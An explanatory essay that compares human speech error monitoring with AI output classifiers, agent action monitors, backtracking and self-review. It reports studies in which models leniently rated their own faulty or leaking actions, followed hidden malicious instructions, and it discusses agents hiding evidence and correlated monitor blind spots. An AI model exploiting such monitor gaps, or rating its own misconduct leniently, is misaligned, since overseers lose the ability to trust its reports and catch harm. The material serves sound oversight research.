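According to Levelt's *main interruption rule*, speakers stop as soon as they detect an error, even in the middle of a word. Gauvin and Hartsuiker describe two findings that support the rule. Speakers who correct an error often break off without regard to word boundaries, and they complete short wrong words more often than long ones, as we would expect if stopping takes a roughly fixed time. The rule has an exception for words that are imprecise but not wrong. For example, a speaker who wants to change "a glass" to "a tall glass" usually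 finishes saying "glass" first.

A speaker who stops at once may then have nothing to say. *How speakers interrupt themselves in managing problems in speaking* (Seyfeddinipur, Kita and Indefrey, 2008) describes a choice between accuracy and fluency. Stopping immediately keeps the spoken part of the error as short as possible, while talking on until the repair is ready avoids a silence. Experiments by Hartsuiker and others suggest that people sometimes talk on until the repair is ready.

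Repairs often start with no pause after the cutoff, so speakers must have prepared them while still saying the wrong word. This is compatible with the rule that speakers stop as soon as they detect an error, because in Hartsuiker and Kolk's model they start planning the interruption and the repair at the same moment. The rule is harder to reconcile with Nooteboom and Quené's estimate that speakers sometimes continue for more than a second after detecting an error internally. If these speakers did notice the error before saying it, they did not stop as soon as they could. But nobody can observe the moment of detection, and some speakers may have noticed late.

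The same timings can help show how many errors speakers remove silently. In Hartsuiker and Kolk's model, speech stops about 200 milliseconds into an error on average, but the time varies widely, so speech should sometimes stop before the error starts. Nobody would hear those errors, and the recorded times would look like a bell curve with its left side cut off at zero. Nooteboom and Quené looked for these missing times in two experiments with Dutch tongue twisters such as "wok rapper roeper wal". They found that very few short times were missing and concluded that people rarely or never repair sound errors silently while talking.

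This result seriously challenges the idea that an editor greatly distorts the record of sound errors. It also fits poorly with Nooteboom and Quené's own earlier account of "gas bait", in which speakers silently rejected "gad bame". Perhaps people have more time to edit what they prepare in advance. Nooteboom and Quené accept that silent repair is possible when someone plans speech for later use, and that it may be more common for errors of wording or grammar. We can therefore conclude little from their result about taboo remarks that a speaker has time to reconsider.

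Speakers also leave many errors unrepaired. In the second tongue-twister experiment, they repaired 73% of errors at the start of the first word and 59% at the start of the fourth. In the middle of those words, they repaired 56% and 26%. Nooteboom and Quené attribute the lower rates in the middle of words to attention, which they think falls as the rest of the word becomes predictable. Quené and Nooteboom's *Self-Monitoring of Speech Errors* reanalysed four experiments in which speakers detected and repaired only 483 of 1,803 provoked errors, or 27%. Meringer's figure of 70–80% for sound errors evidently does not apply to all human speech.

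### Where the right word comes from

In Levelt's account, a speaker who detects an error builds the word again. Nooteboom and Quené propose that she often doesn't need to. The right word was competing with the wrong one when she made the error, and it may still be active, so she can switch to it immediately.

The theory predicts that speakers will find it harder to repair an error after a long delay, because the competing word will have lost activation. In the 2017 experiments, the pause between cutoff and repair was about 200 milliseconds longer after late detection than after early detection. The theory also predicts that an error with one strong competitor will be easier to deal with than an error with several. In their reanalysis, Nooteboom and Quené found that speakers caught 235 of 273 single provoked slips early (86%), but only 65 of 179 other errors (36%).

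These results fit the theory but don't rule out a restart, since a fresh attempt could also be slower after a complicated error. A further reanalysis by Nooteboom and Quené (2020), in *Repairing speech errors*, supported the theory mainly for multiple errors and not for single errors that the task had not provoked. However, Gauvin and Hartsuiker describe experiments in which speakers found a new word easier to produce if it was related in meaning to the abandoned one, and harder if it sounded similar. The abandoned word therefore affects the repair even when a speaker starts again.

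Burgess and Nozari (2022), in *A conflict-based model of speech error repairs in humans*, built this idea into a simulation of the double check that Nozari describes. After 20 time steps, the model produces "cat" or "dog", whichever is more active. If the other word is more active at step 25, the model switches to it. The model relies on the right word tending to gain on the wrong one as random noise averages out.

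This simple check repaired 76% of errors, but it also replaced 1.8% of correct words with wrong ones. The model makes an error on about 2% of words, so in 10,000 words the check would repair about 152 of 200 errors and spoil about 176 of 9,800 correct words. That would leave about 224 errors, compared with 200 without the check.

Burgess and Nozari therefore allow a repair only when conflict is high. They define conflict as

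conflict = ln(1 / |activation of "cat" − activation of "dog"|).

With a criterion of 4.25, the model changes its answer only when the gap is smaller than about 0.014. In 10,000 words, it repairs about 124 errors (62%) and spoils about 69 correct words (0.7%). This is a net improvement only because the model makes so many errors. At the human rate of one slip per thousand words, spoiled words would again outnumber repairs, by 70 to 6.

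The simulation also failed to reproduce one feature of human repair. People who described cartoons with sentences like "The yellow curtain jumped over the brown window" made more errors on the second noun and repaired a larger share of them, whereas the model repaired a slightly smaller share. Burgess and Nozari fixed this by having the model track how much conflict each position usually produces and strengthen the input for the intended word when conflict is unusually high. The revised model matches the data, but they chose two of its settings to produce that match, so it shows that such a mechanism could work, but not that people have it.

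A system that switches whenever another word becomes the stronger candidate can also switch away from the right word. Nozari cites a man with aphasia, described by Kohn in 1984, who was trying to say "igloo". After several attempts such as "ajglu", he said the word correctly, then went back to "ajglu" and made about nine more attempts before he said it again. Even then he repeated it twice. Nozari argues that he can't have been comparing his words with a clear target, or he would have stopped. Alternatively, he may have had a target but failed to recognise that he had reached it. Either way, he could keep producing repairs without knowing when to stop.

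Other people with aphasia know that a word is wrong but can't replace it. In a study by Schuchard, Middleton and Schwartz that Nozari describes, speakers rejected 38% of meaning errors and 8% of sound errors without offering a replacement. These rejections came faster than repairs. Detecting an error and knowing the right answer are evidently separate abilities, and an AI system can likewise have one without the other.

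### Holding, streaming and reviewing

A developer can decide how much of an AI model's output to release before a check finishes. The safest option for a written reply is to hold all of it back until an output classifier has scored it. If the model generates 50 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, a user would wait 20 seconds to see the start of a 1,000-token reply. Alternatively, the classifier can check the reply as it streams to the user, or a reviewer can read it afterwards.

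With streaming, the amount that a user sees depends on how often the classifier checks, how long each check takes and how fast the model writes:

maximum exposure = checking interval + (delay × generation speed).

Suppose the model writes 50 tokens a second, and the classifier checks every 20 tokens and needs 0.4 seconds to decide and stop the stream. If harmful text starts just after one check, the model writes 20 tokens before the next check and another 0.4 × 50 = 20 while the classifier works. Up to 40 tokens, or roughly 30 words, reach the user. Checking after every token would reduce this only to 21, because the model would still write 20 tokens during the 0.4-second delay.

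The system could also hold back the latest 40 tokens and show the user only what came before. Any harmful text caught by the first check would then never reach the user, and the user would wait an extra 40 / 50 = 0.8 seconds. A speaker mostly lacks this option. She can pause before talking, but Nooteboom and Quené's results suggest that once she is talking, she rarely stops a sound error before it begins.

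The formula assumes that the classifier recognises harm at the first check after it starts, but the opening of a harmful reply often looks innocent. In their 2025 paper *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues point out that developers often train classifiers on whole replies and then apply them to partial ones, which makes them less accurate. They trained a classifier on about 29,000 exchanges with labels for individual tokens. It performed about as well as classifiers that read the complete text, although it saw on average only the first 18% of a reply.

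For a 500-token reply, 18% is 90 tokens. If the user could see the text as the model wrote it, they would already have seen those 90 tokens, plus up to 40 more under the settings above. Early detection therefore shortens the harmful text, but the user still sees some of it unless the system also holds text back. Whether that matters depends on the content, because an insult is still unpleasant when cut off halfway, but a long set of dangerous instructions may be useless.

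Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) also score a reply at each token and can stop it at any point. The system increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Frequent checks can also raise the false-alarm rate, because each check gives a sound reply another chance to cross the criterion. If a sound reply goes through 50 checks, each with an independent 0.01% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 0.5%. Real checks on the same reply are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a developer still has to measure false alarms per reply rather than per check.

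### One action can be too many

A speaker who says "v- horizontal" does almost no damage, because her listener hears only one stray consonant and knows from the repair to ignore it. But an AI agent can delete a customer database with one command, and apologizing afterwards doesn't restore the data.

Counting exposed tokens is therefore misleading for agents. A deletion command may be only 12 tokens long, so a model checked every 20 tokens could finish writing it between checks. But the command does nothing until another program receives all of it and runs it, and a developer can put a check between those two steps.

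Holding every action until it has been checked would be safest but slow. If an agent takes 2,000 actions and each check takes 0.4 seconds, it spends more than 13 minutes waiting. If only 50 of those actions are hard to reverse, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, holding just those adds 20 seconds. The rest, such as reading a file or editing a draft with a saved copy, can be reviewed later. Sorting the actions correctly is difficult, because reading a file can lead to harm if the agent then sends its contents somewhere.

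### Models that backtrack

Developers can also train the generator to abandon a bad start. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), Zhang, Chi and colleagues trained models to write a special marker when they had begun an unsafe reply. The system then discards everything before the marker, and the model starts again. For an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the share of unsafe replies fell from 6.1% to 1.5%, with no loss of helpfulness on the researchers' tests.

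This is close to Levelt's restart. *Backtracking for Safety*, a 2025 paper by Sel, Li and colleagues, argues that a complete restart is wasteful when a long reply is harmless except for one toxic passage. Their model goes back only as far as necessary and rewrites the passage, which is more like a speaker revising part of her plan. The researchers report much less toxicity with little loss of efficiency.

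Discarding text protects the user only if the system hasn't already shown it. If the first 60 tokens of a reply have streamed to the screen, the model can remove them from its record and the interface can blank them out, but the user may have copied them, and a program receiving them will already have read them. Counting only unsafe final replies could therefore understate how often users saw unsafe text. Backtracking also depends on the model detecting the error, and an attacker who can get it to start a harmful reply may also be able to get it to continue.

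### Does a second attempt improve the answer?

When the problem is a wrong answer rather than a harmful one, a developer can ask the model to check its work and try again. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues measured how much this helps and how much it harms in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash mathematics problems, then told it that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any error, without saying whether the solution was right. They then trained the model to correct itself and repeated the test.

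| Share of all problems | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the first attempt | 52.6% | 60.0% |
| Wrong, then put right | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| Right, then spoiled | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| Right at the second attempt | 41.4% | 64.4% |

Before training, asking the model to check its work lowered its accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%. It corrected about 10% of its wrong answers (4.6 of 47.4 percentage points) but changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones (15.8 of 52.6). After training, it corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers and changed 2.3% of its right answers to wrong ones.

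The final score rose by 23 percentage points. Better first attempts account for 7.4 of them, extra repairs for 1.2, and a drop in right answers changed to wrong ones for 14.4. Training mostly taught the model to leave right answers alone, which the man who kept trying to say "igloo" couldn't do. The comparison is limited because the man had damage to his speech system, whereas the model may have changed right answers partly because the prompt suggested that they were wrong.

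Reasoning models, which developers train to check their work without a prompt, seem to turn fewer right answers into wrong ones, but they may not correct many wrong answers either. In *First Try Matters*, a 2025 paper, Kang, Deng and colleagues studied what eight such models wrote after first reaching an answer to problems from five mathematics datasets. Most of this text confirmed the answer, and the models rarely changed it. Cutting the extra checking short saved 24.5% of the reasoning tokens but lowered accuracy by 2.9%.

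One advantage of checking within a chain of thought, rather than correcting a finished reply, is that the user receives only the corrected answer. For example, a model might write 16 for the side of a triangle and change it to 13 before answering. The chain of thought gives the model preparation time like that in which Nooteboom and Quené think people can repair errors silently. The studies of models suggest that time alone isn't enough. A model also needs a reason to change its answer, such as a failed test of the program it has written, and it may detect its own errors less readily than those made by others.

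### When detection comes too late

We would predict from the speech evidence that a monitor can detect an error and still leave the harm in place. Speakers who notice an error late have already said several syllables of it, and people with aphasia may reject a word without being able to replace it. For AI systems, part of this prediction is true by definition, because an irreversible action can't be undone once it has happened. Suppose an agent attempts 100 harmful deletions and a monitor recognises 90 of them. If the monitor checks each command before it runs and blocks the ones it recognises, ten deletions happen. If it checks an hour later, all 100 happen, even though it still recognises 90.

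The prediction is weaker when people can undo the harm. If the company has backups, a review an hour later might let it restore most of the files. A late flag can also lead a developer to suspend the agent before it does the same thing again. Timing should therefore matter most for harms that are both quick and permanent.

Developers could measure this by running the same agent on the same tasks in a closed test environment and changing only when the monitor's verdict takes effect: before each action, shortly after it, or at the end of the task. They would include both reversible and irreversible actions, and count the remaining harm as well as the hit rate. To isolate timing, they would have to give the monitor the same evidence in every condition. In ordinary use, later checks have more evidence. A reviewer at the end of the task can see that an agent copied a file, renamed it and sent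 it to a stranger, while a monitor that has to decide at the first step can see only the copied file. Developers who check early may therefore accept a lower hit rate in exchange for stopping the errors they do catch.

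## Checking oneself and being checked by another

People seem to catch other people's mistakes more easily than their own. Partly for this reason, a reviewer who reads an agent's log an hour later may catch errors that the agent missed.

### Other people's slips

Gauvin and Hartsuiker describe studies by Oomen and Postma in which people caught more errors in another person's speech than in their own. The proportions of meaning errors and sound errors they caught were similar whoever was speaking, which Gauvin and Hartsuiker take as a sign that people monitor themselves and others in similar ways. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because two different monitors could happen to catch the same mix of errors.

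A speaker might miss more of her own errors than someone else's for several reasons. She has to plan her next words while she listens. She also knows what she meant to say. Gauvin, Hartsuiker and Huettig (2013) point out in *Speech monitoring and phonologically-mediated eye gaze in language perception and production* that people can predict their own speech much more accurately than another person's. A strong expectation could lead her to hear the word she meant, just as writers overlook their own typing mistakes. Finally, any error she hears has already passed her internal channel, so the errors she hears may be the ones she is worst at catching.

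Unclear sounds don't seem to explain which errors speakers miss. Nooteboom and Quené played listeners speech fragments from a slip experiment and timed how quickly they identified the first consonant. Gauvin and Hartsuiker report that listeners took longer over errors speakers had caught late than over errors speakers had never caught. If speakers missed errors because the sounds were unclear, the missed errors should have taken listeners longer.

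### When brain damage separates the two

Marshall and colleagues studied people with aphasia, a loss of language ability after brain damage such as a stroke. These people understood speech well but were poor at monitoring their own. According to Gauvin and Hartsuiker, some of them could still monitor another person's speech.

These patients are a problem for the simplest version of Levelt's theory, in which a speaker listens to herself exactly as she listens to others. Roelofs replies that the speaker also has to compare what she understands with what she planned, and that brain damage could impair this comparison while sparing comprehension. He cites a patient whose monitoring improved with therapy but whose naming did not. Marshall and colleagues suggested that therapy had strengthened the meanings of the practised words, which gave the patient something firmer to compare the spoken words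 with.

The opposite pattern also occurs. Marshall, Rappaport and Garcia-Bunuel described a woman with severe auditory agnosia, whose ears worked normally but who could hardly understand speech or other sounds. She did badly at identifying the sound of a kiss, typing, a cow's moo or a familiar tune. Yet she corrected, or tried to correct, many of the sound errors in her own speech, while ignoring her meaning errors.

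She could hardly have caught her sound errors by understanding her own speech. Roelofs suggests that her internal channel was intact, because she was fairly good at picking out items with rhyming names, which people can do by saying the names silently. She may also have felt some errors in her mouth, as speakers seem to do when noise keeps them from hearing themselves. Neither explains why she ignored her meaning errors. To explain that, Roelofs has to assume that meaning and sound are checked separately and that either check can fail without the other, which his model allows.

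Oomen, Postma and Kolk described another patient, G., who had Broca's aphasia, which makes speech slow and effortful. Loud noise impaired healthy speakers' self-monitoring but not G.'s, so G. apparently relied on the internal channel. When listening for errors, G. detected 84% of sound errors, close to healthy listeners' 86%, but only 60% of meaning errors, compared with their 89%. When speaking, though, G. made many sound errors and successfully repaired only 38% of them, compared with 64% of the rarer meaning errors.

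Gauvin and Hartsuiker conclude that G.'s monitoring of sounds was impaired only in speaking. The repair figures are weak evidence for this, because G. often made several attempts to repair a sound error and so must have detected it. G. may instead have had difficulty producing the right sounds.

Group studies have produced conflicting results. Nickels and Howard found no relation between comprehension and attempts at self-correction in 15 people with aphasia, while Dean and colleagues found a relation between comprehension and self-monitoring in 48. A correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to be statistically significant with 15 people, but only about 0.28 with 48, so the smaller study could easily have missed a moderate link.

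The evidence from these patients therefore counts against the idea that self-monitoring is just listening to oneself. Roelofs's version is still consistent with that evidence, but partly because it allows good comprehension with poor monitoring as well as the reverse, so hardly any single patient could contradict it.

An older argument that people monitor their speech through comprehension compares types of aphasia. People with Wernicke's aphasia, who speak fluently but understand poorly, seem less aware of their difficulties than people with Broca's aphasia. Nozari points out that people with Wernicke's aphasia also have more disordered speech. They might say "firple" for "cat", while someone with Broca's aphasia might say "dog" or "cap". The comparison therefore can't show whether their lower awareness comes from poor comprehension or poor production.

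### Weak production, weak detection

Nozari proposes that people detect errors poorly at the stages where they produce words poorly, because a weak stage gives a less useful conflict signal. Her group estimated the strength of the links from meanings to words and from words to sounds in 29 people with aphasia. People with stronger links from meanings to words detected more of their meaning errors, and people with stronger links from words to sounds detected more of their sound errors. Neither set of links predicted detection of the other kind of error, and comprehension scores didn't predict detection either. The group also found the expected relationship for word errors in 62 children and in 20 English–Spanish bilinguals speaking their second language.

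Roelofs doubts that these results support an internal conflict monitor. The researchers counted an error as detected if the person tried to repair it or rejected it, as in "dog … no". By then the person had already said the wrong word and could have heard it. Nozari replies that a monitor with access only to the finished word could not produce a pattern that depends on the strength of each stage.

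Her reply is a good argument against a purely external monitor, but the scoring method allows another explanation. A person with weak links from meanings to words might realise that "dog" is wrong, fail to find "cat" and say nothing. The researchers would then record a missed error even though the person had noticed it.

Nozari agrees with Roelofs that correlations like these are unreliable because they depend on sample size, task and scoring. She adds that a shift in a speaker's criterion could change the relationship, so a study that didn't find it would not disprove her theory. This makes the theory harder to refute. Still, finding the pattern in three quite different groups is good evidence that a speaker's monitor shares some weaknesses of the system it checks. If AI models are similar, a model should be worst at reviewing the kinds of work it does worst.

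### Hearing a word one never said

A speaker should have one clear advantage over a listener because she knows what she meant to say. In *Speakers’ acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) tested how far this knowledge keeps her from being misled by false feedback in her own voice. They analysed data from 78 Swedish speakers in the colour-naming experiment described earlier. Each speaker named 250 ink colours and up to four times heard her own voice say a different word, such as "grön" (green) while she was saying "grå" (grey). After each swap, the question "What did you say?" appeared on the screen.

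When the recording was within 5 to 20 milliseconds of the speaker's voice, 68% of the swaps went undetected. Most of the speakers who noticed something had only a vague suspicion. Speakers took the inserted word for their own in 85% of all undetected swaps, well timed or not. Some reported the wrong word, and others corrected themselves with remarks like "I mean gray". The speakers were evidently paying attention, because after ordinary trials they repeated what they had said 99.4% of the time.

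Gauvin and Hartsuiker quote a much higher detection rate, 73%, from a critique by Meekings and colleagues, who included all trials after a speaker's first detection. Lind, Hall and colleagues (2015) explain in *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension* that they had excluded those trials because the speaker would by then be looking for more swaps.

Excluding the trials after a person first notices a swap can distort the detection rate, and so can including them. Suppose 100 people each hear four swaps, and 40 of them notice every swap while the other 60 notice none. The true detection rate is 40%. Excluding later trials leaves one swap for each person who notices and four for each person who doesn't, so the measured rate falls to 40 out of 280, or 14%. Including them counts people who are alert to swaps because they have already noticed one. The fairest figure is the rate for the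 first swap alone, which Lind and colleagues give as 38%. Most unsuspecting speakers missed the swap, even though poor timing made some swaps easier to notice.

Meekings and colleagues also objected that a recording doesn't sound like the voice speakers hear when they talk, and that the colour task uses up attention needed for monitoring. Lind and colleagues answered that a better imitation would have fooled more people. They also argued that the task made monitoring unusually easy, since the correct answer had just been on the screen.

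A related illusion suggests that people can mistake a voice for their own even when it isn't an exact match. Zheng, MacDonald and colleagues (2011), in *Perceiving a Stranger's Voice as Being One's Own*, found that people who heard a stranger's voice along with their own speech perceived it as a modified version of their own voice. The illusion ended when the stranger's speech no longer matched theirs. Lind's speakers may therefore have accepted "grön" partly because it sounds like "grå".

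The dispute is about what speakers know before they speak. In a second 2014 paper, *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring*, Lind and colleagues contrast comparator accounts with inferential ones. In a comparator account, such as Levelt's, a speaker starts with a definite message and checks her words against it. In an inferential account, she starts with a rougher idea and listens partly to learn what she has said. Lind and colleagues think their results favour the inferential account.

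The self-corrections suggest that speakers still know which colour they intended to name but lack a reliable record of having named it. A speaker who says "I mean gray" has compared her intention with what she heard, as Levelt's theory describes, and corrected an error she hadn't made. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that intentions are vague, especially since the screen supplied the answer. It better supports another of Lind and colleagues' conclusions, that either the internal channel isn't available while people talk or hearing can override it.

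### The same error under two names

AI researchers can make a cleaner comparison between a model's own errors and other people's, because they can present the same error as either. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors in a model's own reply or in the user's message. The simplest example used the question 1 + 1 and the wrong answer 3. The model ended its turn without correcting the 3 in its own reply, but explained that the answer was 2 when the 3 came from the user.

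Tsui measures the difference as a *blind spot*:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message).

Accuracy here is the share of problems on which the model still reaches the right answer. For example, one model got 36.3% right when the error was in its own reply and 55.6% right when it was in the user's message, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.363 / 0.556, or about 35%. The average blind spot for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

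These models were often able to correct the error but didn't. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the average blind spot shrank by 89.3%. Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, then solved 87% of the problems, up from 12%. Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In the ordinary datasets he examined, the typical example contained no words like "wait" or "however" that signal a correction. In two datasets of reasoning text, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

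The experiment doesn't completely isolate authorship. A model that receives an error from a user starts a new turn and has to respond to it, while a model that finds the error in its own reply can stop there. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate the effect of authorship from the effect of the new turn. The errors were also inserted, so they weren't really the models' own.

Tsui therefore also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When he presented these as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models might catch more with a better prompt, but in many of the remaining cases they probably don't know the right answer. This fits the prediction from Nozari's results that a monitor will share the generator's weaknesses, and it suggests that for ordinary mistakes shared ignorance may matter more than leniency.

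Leniency seems to matter more when a model judges its own actions. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on code and computer tasks. They asked for a rating either in the same conversation in which the model had acted or in a fresh one that presented the action as material to review. In one coding test, they measured how often a model would rate a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen faulty one. The figure was 99% in a fresh conversation, 92% when the model rated its patch in a follow-up turn, and 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. Most of the drop came from inflated ratings of faulty code.

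Some effects were larger. In one setting, models became five times as likely to approve code in which they had followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when it had just leaked the document.

The effect depended on the code appearing in the model's own earlier turn. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference. In the coding tests, the effect was much weaker if another model had actually written the code, so models seem to recognise their own work in some way. A developer who tests a self-monitor on stored examples from other sources could easily overestimate how well it will work in use.

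Extra reasoning did not consistently reduce this bias, although reasoning models did well on Tsui's tests. The difference may be because reworking a sum exposes the error, while reconsidering a risk rating can just produce another lenient rating. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple scenarios, so the size of the bias in long agent tasks is uncertain. Developers can largely avoid the bias by having the model judge the action in a fresh conversation, which a speaker can't do with her own sentences.

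### When the reviewer resembles the author

A model that checks its work in a fresh conversation isn't told who wrote it, but it still has the same knowledge and preferences. Khullar and colleagues summarise earlier research on self-preference, the tendency of AI evaluators to favour their own output. GPT-4 could recognise text it had written, and this ability was linked to preferring that text. Other researchers found that models give higher scores to text they find predictable, as their own text necessarily is, and that they favour models from the same family. Self-preference can be harmless if a strong model's answers are better, but Chen and colleagues used problems with checkable answers and found that it was most harmful when the models were wrong.

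Using a different model as the reviewer only partly solves the problem. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models make the same mistakes. Their metric builds on a simpler one,

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. The full metric also takes account of how confident the models are, and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

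Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-form answers without access to the correct ones. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because more accurate models also tend to resemble the judges more. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

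The researchers also compared 130 models from a public leaderboard and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. If this trend has continued, a developer can't assume that a reviewer from another company will be independent. But the evidence is correlational, and the similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions. Two models that miss the same chemistry question might still differ in whether they notice a suspicious command.

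### Words placed in a model's mouth

Self-review would be more useful if a model could consult what it had intended to write. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with an experiment like Lind's speech exchange. He showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but forced the reply to be a random word such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that word, models typically answered that it was an accident.

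A model could give that answer by rereading the conversation and working out that "bread" was an unlikely reply. To find out whether it also used a record of its earlier intention, Lindsey repeated the test, this time adding a pattern of activations that represents bread while the model processed the sentence before the forced word. Claude Opus 4.1 then became more likely to accept "bread" as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for having said it. Lindsey also added an unrelated concept to control for the disturbance itself. Adding the bread pattern after the forced word did not have a similar effect, which suggests that the model was using information from before its reply.

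Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words. Many Claude models showed the effect, Opus 4 and 4.1 most strongly. He calls this kind of introspection highly unreliable. In a separate test, he told models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations, and even at the best settings Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named it only about 20% of the time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also uses the injected-thought task, with strict scoring that gives no credit to a model that denies noticing anything and then names the concept. This task tests whether models notice tampering, so it can't confirm the result about forced words.

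Lind's speakers often accepted a word they hadn't said, while Lindsey's models usually rejected one. This doesn't show that models are better than people at identifying their own intentions, because the words weren't equally plausible. "Green" is a likely slip when someone is naming colours, but "bread" is an odd response to an unrelated sentence. The manipulations also differed, since Lind changed what speakers heard but not their intentions, and Lindsey changed the model's apparent intention but not the word. In both experiments, false evidence could lead speakers or models to claim a word they hadn't chosen.

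### Access and independence

The choice of monitor involves a trade between knowing the plan and being free of the generator's weaknesses.

| Who checks the work | What it knows of the plan | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, in the same conversation | Its chain of thought and, unreliably, its earlier activations | Leniency towards its own work, and the same gaps in knowledge |
| The same model, in a fresh conversation | Whatever the developer passes on | The same gaps in knowledge |
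| A different model | Whatever the developer passes on | Has to infer the intention, and may make similar mistakes |
| A person | Whatever the developer passes on | Has to infer the intention, and works slowly |

A speaker can't show a listener her plan, so if she says "Tuesday" but means "Thursday", the listener will notice only if something else rules Tuesday out. An AI developer can give an outside monitor more information by showing it the chain of thought or the results of an activation probe. Suppose an agent deletes a folder of old results. The command alone doesn't show whether the user asked for this, the agent confused two folders, or the agent was hiding evidence. The monitor could check the user's request and might find the confusion in the chain of thought, but an agent that was hiding evidence might not have written that down.

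Self-review is most useful for catching slips, such as a wrong file name. When the model lacks the knowledge to answer correctly, the developer needs a monitor with different knowledge or a test that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. When the model has a harmful aim, the developer needs an outside monitor, even if that monitor has to guess the model's intention.

Developers may choose the weaker arrangement because a follow-up question in the same conversation can reuse computation the model has already done, while a fresh conversation requires it to process the material again. Khullar and colleagues acknowledge that the saving is tempting, but warn that using a follow-up question probably makes the monitor worse.

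## How several checks combine and what overloads them

Developers can combine a monitor that has access to the generator's plan with one that is independent of the generator. The second monitor is only worth adding if it catches errors that the first one misses. Psycholinguists disagree about whether human speakers have one monitor or several.

### The case for a single monitor

Levelt defended a single monitor partly because it reuses the comprehension system, whereas each of the stage-by-stage monitors in Laver's proposal would be an extra mechanism that serves no other purpose. Levelt also doubted that speakers could consciously compare anything at those stages, since they have no access to them.

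Nozari accepts both criticisms of Laver but thinks Levelt's solution leaves too much out, because a monitor that receives only the finished plan can't regulate earlier steps, such as choosing a word or building a sentence frame. She also argues that a monitor's jobs are too different for one mechanism. A speaker may need to raise her voice, change the structure of a sentence, choose more quickly between two words, or adapt a remark to what her audience already knows. Comparing expected sounds with actual ones would help her adjust her volume but not adapt the remark to her audience. Hickok's model divides the work even within pronunciation, using touch to check individual sounds and hearing to check whole syllables.

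The patients who catch one kind of error but not another seem to support Nozari's account. But Roelofs's model also checks meaning and sound separately, so the two accounts differ less on this point than one would expect from their labels.

Levelt's account isn't clearly more economical than a conflict monitor either, because a conflict monitor uses differences in activation that arise during production anyway. An activation probe takes little extra computation for a similar reason, because it reuses numbers that the model has already computed.

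### Competing for the same resources

A single system that does two jobs can interfere with itself. A speaker's comprehension system, for example, receives each word from both her plan and her voice. Roelofs suggests that she processes the two versions in separate threads. Nozari asks how she would tell the threads apart, and thinks the auditory cortex's weaker response to her own voice offers a better solution. The word she hears would then fade quickly and interfere less with the next one she plans. But the weaker response may also make errors harder to hear, so this solution could protect the internal channel while weakening the external one.

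The best measure of this interference is the 62-millisecond delay that counting aloud caused in Wheeldon and Levelt's 1995 experiment. In Hartsuiker and Kolk's model, a delay that long would use up more than half of the internal check's 100-millisecond head start, and the speaker would stop 262 milliseconds into the error instead of 200. At five syllables a second, the speaker would say about a third of a syllable more before stopping. The experiment measured how quickly people found a sound they were looking for, so it can't show how many errors they would miss.

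Lapses in attention may also matter. Nooteboom and Quené blamed them for the lower repair rates in the middle of words. But speakers can make more errors in one part of a sentence without monitoring it less well, as people did when describing cartoons for Burgess and Nozari.

Talking faster gives a speaker less time to catch each error. If she stops 200 milliseconds into an error, she has said one syllable of it at five syllables a second, or 1.4 at seven. To keep to one syllable at the faster rate, she would have to stop within 143 milliseconds. Speakers do stop sooner when they talk faster, so monitoring speeds up to some extent. However, researchers can measure a stopping time only when a speaker stops, so they can't tell from these times whether she misses more errors when she talks faster.

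Time pressure doesn't always prevent people from stopping mid-error. Nooteboom and Quené's participants broke off more slips between dissimilar sounds when they had to beat a buzzer, though they also had instructions to correct their mistakes. Overall, the speech evidence shows more clearly that load slows monitoring than that it makes monitoring less accurate.

### Errors that two monitors both miss

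Suppose two AI monitors each miss 10% of harmful outputs, and the system blocks an output if either monitor flags it. A harmful output gets through only if both miss it. If m is the miss rate of each monitor, the share that both miss is

joint miss rate = m² + r × m × (1 − m),

where r is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the monitors miss the same outputs. With r = 0, the joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. With r = 0.5, it is

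0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055,

or 5.5%. The second monitor removes nine-tenths of the remaining errors in the first case and less than half in the second.

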